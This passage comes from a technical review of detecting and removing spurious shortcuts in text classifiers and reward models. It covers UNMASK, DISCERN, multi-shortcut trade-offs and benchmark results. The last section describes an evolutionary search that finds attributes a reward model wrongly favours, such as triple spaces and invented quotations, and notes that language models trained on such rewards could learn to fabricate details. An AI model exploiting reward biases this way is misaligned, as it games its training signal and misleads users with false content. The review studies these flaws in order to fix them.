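$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{|\hat{\mathcal{D}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\ell\big(W z(x)+b,\;y\big)+\lambda\,R(W),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $R$ penalises large weights. In the balanced data the shortcut no longer predicts the label, so the new layer has little reason to use it.

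The second stage needs a group-balanced dataset, an obstacle that *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) also notes. Kirichenko and colleagues built theirs from validation examples with group labels. UNMASK instead runs the code for each confirmed cue on the training data. It divides the examples by label and by whether the cue is present, cuts the groups to equal size, and pools the results for all the cues.

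### Toxic comments

CivilComments has hand-made labels for eight identities that a comment may mention, and the standard score is the worst accuracy over the 16 combinations of identity and toxicity. UNMASK produced ten cues without using the identity labels. Six of these contain words for the labelled identities, together covering all except "male" and "female".

With nine of these cues, DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-made groups. The two results are effectively tied, since UNMASK's figure varied by about two points between runs and the 2022 model started from a lower baseline of 55.6%. That is still a good result for UNMASK, which needed no identity labels to build its groups. The nine cues exclude one based on interjections, which failed on BERT when GPT-4o removed it alone. Including it gave 70.7%,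 a difference well within the variation between runs.

To see what the search contributes, Ravuru and Srivastava kept the remedy the same and changed only the source of the cues:

| Source of the cues | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| PMI words that pass UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
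| GPT-4o's candidates without any tests | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

Word counts with proper statistical tests achieved over two thirds of UNMASK's gain. The ten words with the highest PMI are all insults, with no identities among them, yet groups built from them still helped. Part of the gain on this dataset therefore probably comes from balancing toxic and non-toxic examples, regardless of which cue defines the groups. The 3.7 points by which UNMASK beats the best word-count method are the part of the gain attributable to GPT-4o's candidates.

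Under product of experts, the words selected by PMI, a word-count method, gave a higher worst-group accuracy (69.3%) than UNMASK's cues (66.0%). For all eight identities, the model trained with UNMASK's cues was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones, apparently because it had learned to discount mentions of identity. Averaged over the 16 groups, the two models' accuracies were within half a point of each other, so the choice between them depends on whether false alarms or missed abuse is worse.

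### HANS and the reversed ranking

The remedies rank differently on MNLI. These are the results for BERT, where the second row adds extra weight for rare combinations of cue and label:

| Training | HANS | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Product of experts, weighted by group | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 58.2% | Not run |
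| DFR, retraining the whole model | 56.8% | 67.0% |
| DFR, last layer only | No gain | 71.8% |

The largest gain on HANS was 12.58 points, while accuracy on MNLI fell by about one point or less. Accuracy on the entailed HANS pairs stayed above 97%, so the model didn't simply predict entailment less often. But it still got only 19% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs right, up from 1%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

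Naming the shortcut scored nearly seven points higher than Just Train Twice. But the comparison leaves out the strongest competing method from earlier work, the weak model that Utama and colleagues trained on a small sample.

The evidence for the search itself is weaker here than on CivilComments. With product of experts, the words from PMI, the subset of them that passed the tests, and GPT-4o's untested candidates all gave about 60.5% on HANS, compared with 63.8% for UNMASK. The three simpler methods had only one run each. On the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, they scored about 40%, while UNMASK's three runs scored 51%, 75% and 37%.

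Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that DFR fails on MNLI because a single layer can't correct for patterns spread across three labels. That may be part of the reason, but Kirichenko and colleagues raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 65.9% to 74.7% by retraining only that layer. In UNMASK's experiment, the same step lowered it from 62.1% to 37.9%. UNMASK takes its balanced groups from the training data, which may explain the drop, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that examples the model hadn't trained on worked much better. Repeating the experiment with held-out examples would test this.

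Reducing measured reliance didn't guarantee better accuracy either. On new edits that removed the confirmed cues, DFR cut BERT's average probability shift by 62%, compared with 52% for product of experts. But product of experts improved accuracy on HANS by 11 points, while DFR didn't improve it.

### Preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on data for testing reward models, which learn from preference judgements to score answers and help train other language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) has six parts, each made of prompts with chosen and rejected answers. The search found these patterns, among others:

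- Focus: answers of more than 300 words were more often rejected (odds ratio 6.4).
- Safety: answers with an apology were more often chosen (25.5), and so were refusals in reply to prompts about personal information (161).
- Math: answers with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" were more often chosen (22.7).
- Factuality: answers with section headers were more often chosen (2.8).
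- Ties: answers much longer than the prompt were more often rejected (2.0).

In the sixth part, on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates passed. *RewardBench 2* gives "Answer without the letter u" as an example of such an instruction. A pattern that is right for one of these prompts would be wrong for the next, so this part may have no simple surface cues. Alternatively, such cues may exist but the candidates may have been unable to express them.

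The paper says the search recovers known biases of reward models, but it didn't test any reward models. The patterns the search found describe which answers the benchmark counts as correct. A reward model that favoured long answers would do worse on Focus and Ties, because long answers there tend to be the rejected ones.

Several patterns may not be shortcuts. Refusing to reveal personal information is often the right answer. In Ties, answers containing the names of Harry Potter's school houses were chosen more often, probably because a question called for one. The maths phrase is more likely to be a shortcut, since it has nothing to do with whether a solution is correct. The section headers are a weaker cue than their place on the list suggests. Answers with headers were chosen 47% of the time, and the odds ratio implies about 24% for answers without them.

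### Finding what is already published

Papers had described all three MNLI shortcuts by 2019, and GPT-4o's training data very likely included descriptions of them. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the pipeline as independently rediscovering these biases, but GPT-4o could have produced the same list from its training data without learning anything from the examples.

The set-up makes this worse in two ways. First, GPT-4o received no labels, so it couldn't detect that negation correlates with contradiction. It had to guess which patterns tend to be shortcuts, and its training would shape those guesses. Second, the prompt gives "set intersection for word overlap" and length ratios as examples of what the code may check, which points towards two of the three shortcuts GPT-4o found.

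The statistical tests and edits don't depend on where a candidate came from, so they still provide evidence that BERT uses these cues. It is unclear whether the search would work on a new dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search with gpt-oss-120b, which proposed nine of the same ten MNLI cues. Anyone can download this model, which makes the method easier to reproduce, but it was probably trained on the same papers. A better test would use a dataset newer than the model, or an unusual planted shortcut that no paper describes.

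Frequent use of "you", a cue in CivilComments, is the most promising sign of real discovery in the UNMASK results. It isn't among the dataset's identity labels, and removing it along with any other cues present lowered the probability BERT gave to "toxic" by 40 points.

Zhong and colleagues found a clearer case in SUBJ, a dataset researchers often used to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. GPT-3 described the two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films, which is how the dataset's creators had collected them in 2004. Many recent papers had overlooked this. Zhong and colleagues showed GPT-3 which class each example belonged to, so it could compare the two classes directly. Examples shown with their labels can't also provide an independent test of the candidate, but UNMASK already holds back 30% of its data for that purpose.

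### Shortcuts that code can't express

Code works well for shortcuts based on words, length or formatting. It can't easily express a sarcastic tone, a topic or a style of argument, and Ravuru and Srivastava list such shortcuts among those UNMASK can't capture. A plain-language description can cover them, but a model must then judge which texts fit it.

Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, took that route, starting from a classifier's mistakes:

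1. Group labelled validation examples by similarity of meaning, and keep the groups where the classifier makes more errors than average.
2. Have GPT-3.5 describe what the examples in such a group have in common.
3. Have another model, Mixtral, check the description against examples inside and outside the group. GPT-3.5 revises it until it fits more than 80% of those inside and less than 20% of those outside, or until five rounds are over.
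4. Use the description to generate new training examples, or to pick unlabelled ones for people to label.

The description for one group of news articles was about debates over legal and regulatory issues in technology, which no short list of words would capture well. With 1,000 generated examples, accuracy on the news dataset rose from 75.8% to 83.4%, compared with 80.7% when the language model imitated the misclassified examples without a description. On the other two datasets, the descriptions added only about one point. When people labelled the new examples instead, picking the ones the classifier was least confident about usually worked better than using the descriptions, especially when there were few new examples.

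The descriptions also help people judge whether a new example belongs to an error-prone group. In a study with 24 participants, those who read the descriptions were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only examples from the group.

But DISCERN doesn't use counterfactual edits, so its descriptions show where the classifier fails without establishing why. The classifier may be relying on a shortcut, or it may have seen too few articles about technology law, which is plausible because Menon and Srivastava deliberately trained it on only 1,500 articles. Like other searches based on errors, DISCERN can also miss a shortcut that causes no mistakes in the validation data. UNMASK could still find that shortcut if the language model proposed it.

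## Several shortcuts in one task

The ten cues that UNMASK found in MNLI amount to about three shortcuts, and a model can use all three at once. Removing only one of several shortcuts can make some predictions worse.

Suppose a task has two equally common labels and three cues, each of which always points to one label or the other. The genuine cue points to the correct label 80% of the time, shortcut A 95% and shortcut B 90%. Once the label is known, the cues are independent. The most accurate way to combine them is to give a cue that is right with probability $q$ the weight

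$$w=\ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

and choose the label with the larger total. The weights are 1.39 for the genuine cue, 2.94 for A and 2.20 for B.

In the examples where A is right and B misleads, A outweighs B by about 0.75. This is less than the weight of the genuine cue, so the genuine cue determines the answer and accuracy is 80%. If A alone is removed, B always outweighs the genuine cue and accuracy falls to 0%.

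| A | B | Share of examples | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Right | Misleads | 9.5% | 80% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Misleads | Right | 4.5% | 80% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Misleads | Misleads | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| All examples | | 100% | 96.7% | 90% | 95% | 80% |

Removing A leaves B's weight at 2.20, so the model doesn't rely on B more than before. B's effect now shows in these examples because A no longer cancels it.

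Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, turns this into a general rule for linear models with independent cues. For examples where the genuine cue is right, let

$$M = w_{\text{genuine}}+\sum_{\text{right}}w_j-\sum_{\text{misleading}}w_j,$$

where the sums run over the shortcuts that nobody has removed. The model is correct if $M$ is positive. Removing a shortcut $j$ that is right in these examples turns a correct answer into a wrong one exactly when $0<M\le w_j$. In the example, $M$ is 2.13 and A's weight is 2.94.

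Alavi also proves that, in this model, removing a shortcut never hurts the worst group, because every remaining shortcut misleads in that group. Removing every shortcut isn't always necessary. If B were right only 75% of the time, its weight would be 1.10, and removing A would be enough because the genuine cue would outweigh B.

### Cars, backgrounds and cows

The best-known experiment on this problem used images, so it is only indirect evidence about text. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding a second object beside each car. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. The two matches are independent,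 so both cues are correct in 90.25% of the images, only one is correct in 9.5%, and neither is correct in 0.25%.

The table shows accuracy on data like the training data, and then how many points accuracy drops when one or both cues mislead. The first column lists the labels each method used during training.

| Method | Accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
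| Ordinary training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for 1 epoch | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for 2 epochs | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
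| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With background labels alone, group DRO reduced the damage from misleading backgrounds but more than doubled the damage from misleading objects. With object labels alone, the reverse happened. Li and colleagues describe this as fixing one shortcut and amplifying the other. The example above suggests another explanation, that the repaired cue had been compensating for the other one. The accuracies don't show which explanation is right. Accuracy improved when both cues misled, as Alavi's rule predicts for the worst group, so worst-group accuracy alone would not have revealed the harm to the other groups.

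Just Train Twice doesn't need to know the shortcuts for training, but it had the same problem. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the ordinary model's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. A first model stopped after one epoch therefore makes mistakes mainly where the background is misleading, and the second model learns to correct for the background. Stopping an epoch later shifts the correction towards the object. No single stopping point exposed both shortcuts well, which is a serious difficulty for methods that treat whatever a weak model learns as the only shortcut.

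Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, did best when both cues were misleading. It makes one kind of edited image for each shortcut, here by swapping backgrounds or objects between the two classes. Each kind of edited image is used to train a separate final layer, as are the unedited images, and all the final layers share the rest of the network. Another classifier learns to recognise which kind of edit an image has had, and at test time its output sets the weight of each final layer.

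Last Layer Ensemble doesn't need a shortcut label for every image, but someone has to know how many shortcuts there are, what type each one is, and how to edit it. It also trains on the same kind of mismatch that the test measures, so its small gaps are little evidence of how it would handle a third, unlisted shortcut. Honda and colleagues' mixture of experts doesn't require any of this knowledge about the shortcuts, but nothing guarantees that its experts will use different cues.

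Alavi repeated the experiment with bird photographs that had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training on images with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Training on images with the watermark switched on or off at random lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with swapped backgrounds, to 85.8% with random watermarks, and to 98.2% with both. The drops in accuracy were much smaller than in the example, probably because the network had already learned to recognise birds well.

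### Studies with text

The closest text counterpart comes from question answering. *Think Twice* (2023) applied remedies for one known shortcut at a time to a BERT model trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that addressing one shortcut also changed the model's reliance on the others. An earlier paper, *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (Wu, Moosavi and colleagues, 2020), handles the shortcuts together by weighting each training example according to all the known shortcuts it contains and how strong each one is in the data. Like Last Layer Ensemble, this method requires a list of known shortcuts.

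Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) built natural language inference test sets in which several cues point towards entailment, described in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*. The five cues are high word overlap, similar meaning, a hypothesis shorter than the premise, a word such as "might", and a man in a mostly male occupation. In one set of 6,000 pairs, every pair contains all five cues. In another, every pair contains a random three. The correct labels are balanced in both sets, so the cues do not predict the label.

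The paper, since revised to include newer models, reports a steep fall from three cues to five:

| Model | Three cues | Five cues | Three cues, with reasoning | Five cues, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 55.8% | 87.9% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 61.1% | 82.3% | 63.4% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that simple biases mislead models more as they accumulate. But the neutral pairs in the five-cue set have a problem. In one, the premise is about a constable called Alex and the hypothesis begins with "He". The pair counts as neutral because the premise doesn't give Alex's gender. Most readers would assume that "He" means Alex and judge only the rest of the sentence, which the premise supports. A model that read every neutral pair this way and got every other pair right would score 67%.

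All the neutral pairs in the five-cue set depend on this pronoun, while only some pairs in the three-cue set include the occupation cue. The fall may therefore come largely from one disputed kind of item rather than from the number of cues. Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score by 17 points on three cues and by about one point on five, which fits this explanation. A better test would add cues one at a time to the same pairs and leave the pronoun out.

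On the five-cue set, the best of four existing remedies for prompted models raised the score of Qwen3-235B, the largest open model tested, only from 53.2% to 54.8%. For Gemma 3 27B, the best remedy raised the score from 46.7% to 52.2%, but adding three ordinary MNLI examples to the prompt gave 59.6%.

### Remedies for many text cues at once

In *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, Zhou and Bansal (2020) addressed two MNLI shortcuts together, contradiction words and word overlap. Adding training data could not fully remove the model's bias. They had more success training the main model alongside a small one whose only input is which words are present, and forcing the two to learn unrelated representations. This resembles the methods that use a weak model, and it can discourage the main model from relying on any cue that depends on the words alone.

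Removing many correlations from the data has had conflicting results. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) reweighted the examples in two datasets to reduce thousands of correlations between single words and labels at once. Models trained on the reweighted data still showed strong signs of the same biases, and the bias for word pairs got worse. Schwartz and Stanovsky had given a similar warning about balancing single words.

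Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) had more success in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. They generated new examples and discarded those that contributed to spurious correlations, using the same kind of z-statistic as the test for single words. When they added product of experts, they got better results on the hard parts of SNLI and MNLI than with any earlier method they compared. However, the two studies measured different things, and a model can get more hard examples right while keeping much of its bias towards particular words.

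*MiMu*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), tries to reduce several unknown shortcuts at once. It first trains a BERT model with an extra penalty for confident mistakes. It then trains a second model on the first one's outputs, hiding a random 20% of the positions the second model could attend to so that it can't depend on a few fixed words. The two models' attention on the remaining positions must also stay similar.

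This raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 70.7%, compared with 69.2% for the best older method that used hand-made word-overlap features. On PAWS, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% on pairs that aren't paraphrases but fell from 85.2% to 69.8% on real paraphrases. Both test sets are built around word order and overlap, so the text results don't show that the method removes several shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues tested that only on images, where accuracy with a misleading background and watermark rose from 74.2% to 78.7%.

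Recent text experiments still tend to plant one shortcut at a time. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted three types of shortcut, which differ in how they arise, in each of three datasets and tested invariant learning on all nine combinations. Invariant learning beat ordinary training by 7 to 58 points when the shortcut's link to the label reversed. It could drop the planted shortcut because the shortcut's strength differed between the two training environments, but it would have kept a second shortcut that was equally strong in both.

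In a small text experiment in Alavi's paper, training on all twelve available kinds of rewrite worked better than searching for which kinds to use. Using all twelve gave 64.7% on HANS, compared with 62.4% when the kinds were chosen by testing the model, 62.8% when they were chosen from the model's mistakes, and 59.0% for ordinary training. The search through mistakes confirmed only stylistic cues, although HANS tests sentence structure. When rewrites are easy to produce and harmless, using all of them may be better than searching for the right ones, but someone still has to think of the kinds to include.

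Work on social bias in language models has a similar result. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) used a score that combines language ability with freedom from stereotypes. It found that remedies aimed at racial bias lowered the models' score on profession by 3.20 points on average, while remedies aimed at profession bias itself lowered it by almost as much, 3.16 points. General damage to the models would explain both drops without any shift from one bias to another.

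### Why groups run out of examples

With $c$ labels and $k$ cues that are each present or absent, the number of groups is

$$c\cdot 2^k.$$

UrbanCars has two labels and two binary cues, so it has eight groups. With MNLI's three labels, the ten MNLI cues from UNMASK would give $3\cdot 2^{10}=3{,}072$ groups. MNLI has about 393,000 training examples, or 128 per group if they were spread evenly, but the groups that matter most are the rarest. If each shortcut is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all $k$ shortcuts are wrong on a fraction $0.05^k$ of the examples. In a million examples, that is an average of 2,500 for two shortcuts, 125 for three and less than one for five.

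Balancing by cutting every group to the size of the smallest therefore keeps only 10% of the data with one such shortcut, 1% with two and 0.1% with three. In UrbanCars, accuracy on data like the training data was about 93% after balancing for one shortcut and 71.1% after balancing for both. Balancing for both made the model much less sensitive to the two cues, but left it only 1% of the images to learn from.

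UNMASK avoids the multiplication by balancing for each cue separately and pooling the results. For ten cues and three labels, this needs only 60 groups. But a set balanced for B still contains A's correlation. In the opening example, A is right 50% of the time in a set balanced for A and 95% in a set balanced for B, so it is right 72.5% of the time when two sets of equal size are pooled. With ten independent cues, each with its own set of that size, A would still be right 90.5% of the time. Real cues overlap, so balancing for one partly balances for others, but the pooled data may still be unbalanced.

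### Cues that occur together

Overlap also makes a model harder to test. Suppose B is an exact copy of A, and both are right 95% of the time. Together they provide a single piece of evidence with a weight of 2.94. A model could give all the weight to A, all to B, or 1.47 to each, and its predictions on the training data would be identical. Removing A from a text would then change the model's total by 2.94, 0 or 1.47 respectively. A test that removes only A could therefore find no reliance on A, even if the next training run produces a model that relies on it completely. Removing both A and B changes the total by 2.94 however the weight is divided.

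Such exact copies are rare, but near copies are common. For example, two of UNMASK's cues are "more than two shared words" and "shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence". Removing the first cue leaves at most two shared words, so the second can remain only if the shorter sentence has three words or fewer. For nearly all MNLI pairs, no edit can remove the first cue without also removing the second, so UNMASK's joint edits are the only option.

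Even when cues are independent, editing one cue at a time can miss a shortcut if the test counts only changed answers. In the opening example, all three cues are right in 68% of cases, giving a total of 6.53. Reversing A lowers this to 0.64, and reversing B lowers it to 2.13. Both totals are still positive, so neither edit changes the answer, but the probability of the correct label falls from 99.9% to 65% when A is reversed and to 89% when B is reversed.

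Alavi studied an image network with eight planted shortcuts. A test that checked whether altering one shortcut changed the model's answer found none of them in three of five runs, because the other seven kept the answer the same. A test that measured the change in the model's score found all eight.

### What a search needs to report

A search that reports only the strongest shortcut can therefore do harm. In the opening example, it would report A, and removing A would lower one group's accuracy from 80% to 0%. A useful search lists every cue that substantially affects the model, along with the size of each effect. By Alavi's rule, the remaining shortcuts are safe to leave only if their combined weight is smaller than that of the genuine cue. Nobody knows that weight exactly in real tasks, so it is also necessary to check accuracy for each combination of the main cues that has enough examples.

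For each pair of cues, the report should give how often they occur together, how many examples have one without the other, and what happens when an edit removes both. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) tested the removal of both cues in UrbanCars by replacing the background and removing the object, both separately and in the same image. If two edits have little effect separately but a large effect together, the model can probably use either cue in place of the other.

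The search also has to start again after each remedy, because a strong shortcut can hide a weaker one. In one of Alavi's runs on the bird photographs, searching the model's mistakes revealed the watermark only after training had addressed the background shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a score based on how readily a model learns a feature can miss a shortcut that the model learns later than another. A remedy can also create a new shortcut, as McCoy and colleagues' added examples did.

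To decide when to stop a repeated search, Alavi compares each edit with edits that shouldn't matter. When these comparison edits were small changes such as cropping, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 irrelevant edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type, but it confirmed none of them when the comparison edits were the same kind of change as the edit being tested.

Stopping early with a weak shortcut still in place leaves less room for bad edits in the training data. Suppose B is right 75% of the time and nobody removes it, because the genuine cue outweighs it. If the model trains on edited examples, and a fraction $\delta$ of the edits reverse the genuine cue while keeping the old label, the genuine cue gets weaker. In Alavi's linear model it still outweighs B only if

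$$\delta<\frac{0.80-0.75}{2(0.80)-1}\approx 8\%.$$

With B removed too, the limit is 50%. Image networks got worse gradually instead of failing at a sharp threshold, so these limits are only a rough guide. But given the share of borderline edits in UNMASK, an 8% error rate is a realistic concern for anyone who trains on such edits.

Reward models are likely to have all these problems, because they score answers using several correlated cues, such as length and agreement with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model's bias towards only one cue can shift the models trained with it towards the remaining cues.

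## Searching for unwanted preferences in a reward model

Developers train language models to earn high scores, or rewards, from a reward model, so a shortcut in one reward model can shape the behavior of every language model trained with it. Papers on reward models usually call these shortcuts biases.

### How a shortcut reaches the trained model

Developers train most reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better answer. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the usual loss is

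$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the model gives it an 88% chance of being the better one, and the loss is 0.13. Only the difference matters, so the model can reduce its loss by using anything that tends to differ between preferred and rejected answers, including length and bold type.

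The next stage trains a language model to earn high rewards while staying close to its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As *Reward Bias Substitution* sets out, the ideal result is

$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but one has bold headings that earn it an extra point. With $\beta=0.5$, the trained model should give that answer $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as the other.

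Real training can only reward answers that the language model produces. A shortcut that never appears in its answers may therefore have no effect, however much the reward model favours it.

### Defining a bias with two models

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested a reward model directly, whereas UNMASK searched preference data. They looked for attributes that the reward model favoured and a judge model disfavoured. An attribute is any feature of an answer describable in words, such as ending with "Hope this helps!". The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stood in for human readers.

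They measure both preferences on counterfactual pairs, which a language model makes by adding the attribute to an answer. The reward model's bias towards attribute $A$ is the average change in score:

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[R(x,y^{i}_{A=1})-R(x,y^{i}_{A=0})\big].$$

Here $i$ numbers the pairs for a prompt, and $A=1$ marks the version with the attribute. The judge only chooses between the two versions, so its preference is a win rate:

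$$J(A)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\,J(x,y^{i}_{A=1},y^{i}_{A=0}),$$

where $J$ is 1 if the judge chooses the version with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The attribute is a bias if $R(A)>0$ and $J(A)<0.5$. For example, suppose three rewrites change the reward by +2, +1 and −0.5, while the judge prefers the original twice and calls the third pair a tie. Then $R(A)$ is 0.83 and $J(A)$ is 0.17, so the attribute counts as a bias.

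The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, an open model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Its preferences depend on the topic. Turning an answer into a list raised the reward by 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts, but by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. Wang and colleagues therefore searched 20 topics separately, using prompts written by language models.

### Propose, test, select, mutate

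The search is evolutionary, which means that it keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly replaces the weaker ones with variations on the stronger ones:

1. **Propose.** Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model compares answers to the same prompt and proposes attributes that might explain the scores. After merging similar proposals, the search starts with 64 candidates.
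2. **Test.** A rewriter adds each attribute to a batch of answers, which gives $R(A)$ and $J(A)$.
3. **Select.** The search drops candidates with the weakest reward bias and those the judge likes best. It then keeps the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier, which consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
4. **Mutate.** A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the search returns to step 2.

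Wang and colleagues reverse the scores they give the proposing model, so that high-reward answers look like bad ones. This encourages the model to look for flaws. Their prompt doesn't mention reward model biases, because they didn't want the model to list biases described in its training data.

After five rounds of testing and 320 candidates, at most ten remain for each topic. Wang and colleagues test these on new prompts, using rewriters from three companies. Then, by hand, they remove duplicates and keep only the attributes that people would find undesirable.

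### Results on Skywork-V2-8B

The search produced 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows seven of these, with the range across the three rewriters:

| Attribute | Topic | Change in reward | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% |
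| Claims to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11–12% |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8–18% |
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | Conspiracy theories | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17–26% |
| Checklist for reporting the behaviour | Unethical requests | +0.6 to +2.1 | 12–33% |
| Mistakes that lead to getting caught | Unethical requests | +0.1 to +1.9 | 21–57% |
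| Encourages gathering evidence | Conspiracy theories | −0.2 to +2.1 | 11–55% |

The evidence for the last two of the 10 biases is weaker. The significance test requires a clear result from two of the three rewriters for each model, but not necessarily the same two. For both attributes, only GPT-5 mini's rewrites clearly showed the reward model and the judge disagreeing. With Claude Haiku 4.5's rewrites, the judge didn't disfavor the attribute, and with Grok 4.1 Fast's, the reward didn't clearly rise. Requiring the same two rewriters would leave eight biases.

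Some of the other preferences may also have a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues show randomly chosen pairs of answers for the quotation, the mental health advice and the mistakes that lead to getting caught. All nine original answers are a sentence or two long, and most decline to help. Skywork-V2-8B may just score a refusal higher when anything is added to it. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would test this.

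### From a typo to triple spaces

That explanation can't account for the triple spaces, which add no content. The search reached them in four steps:

| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

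The search began in this direction because one sampled answer contained a typo. The first two attributes lowered the reward, so the search would have stopped before reaching spacing if it had kept only attributes that raised the reward.

Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. Adding triple spaces raised the average reward on 13 topics and lowered it on 7, with effects from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The average effect over the 20 topics is only +0.07, so a search that mixed the topics together would probably have missed this bias. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model trained with Skywork-V2-8B might never learn to use triple spaces, since ordinary answers are so unlikely to contain them.

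### Rewards for invented detail

The unsourced quotation was a sign of a broader problem. In one example, a user asks whether an update to the game Elden Ring secretly let players on different systems play together (crossplay). The original answer is that the model can't verify this. The rewriter adds a made-up quotation from the game's developer, "No crossplay changes".

Wang and colleagues then tested an attribute they wrote themselves, giving specific, subtly false details about the made-up event. It raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, and its win rate with the judge was 16%. This bias is much more likely to matter in training than a bias toward triple spaces, because language models already invent details without encouragement. The result also shows that the wording a search returns may describe only a special case of what the reward model favours.

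### How much the loop adds and what it misses

Wang and colleagues tested whether the repeated rounds help by comparing three searches of 320 candidates each. The five-round search found the strongest and most varied biases, followed by the three-round search and then the search that tested all its candidates at once. This ranking is tentative because they ran each search only once and only six topics produced any biases.

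They also checked whether the proposing step could find planted biases. They changed the rewards for answers that opened with a word like "Sure", had section headers or contained lists. The step found an attribute most reliably when some of the sampled answers had it and others didn't. It therefore has trouble with rare attributes such as triple spaces, which none of the sampled answers they checked contained. Mutation may be the only way to find such attributes.

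Recall stayed high even when random noise almost hid the planted preference. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposing model doesn't only suggest attributes that separate high scores from low ones. It may also be guessing likely biases, as GPT-4o may have done in UNMASK, and the three planted ones are easy to guess. The test is therefore weak evidence that the search would find an unfamiliar bias. It also covered only the first step, with ten trials per setting.

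### Starting from the preference data

A reward model may learn an unwanted preference because the people who labelled its training data had it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for such preferences in the data, without testing a reward model.

Movva and colleagues embed each answer in a pair and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then splits the difference into 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. They describe and check the features much as Dugan and colleagues did.

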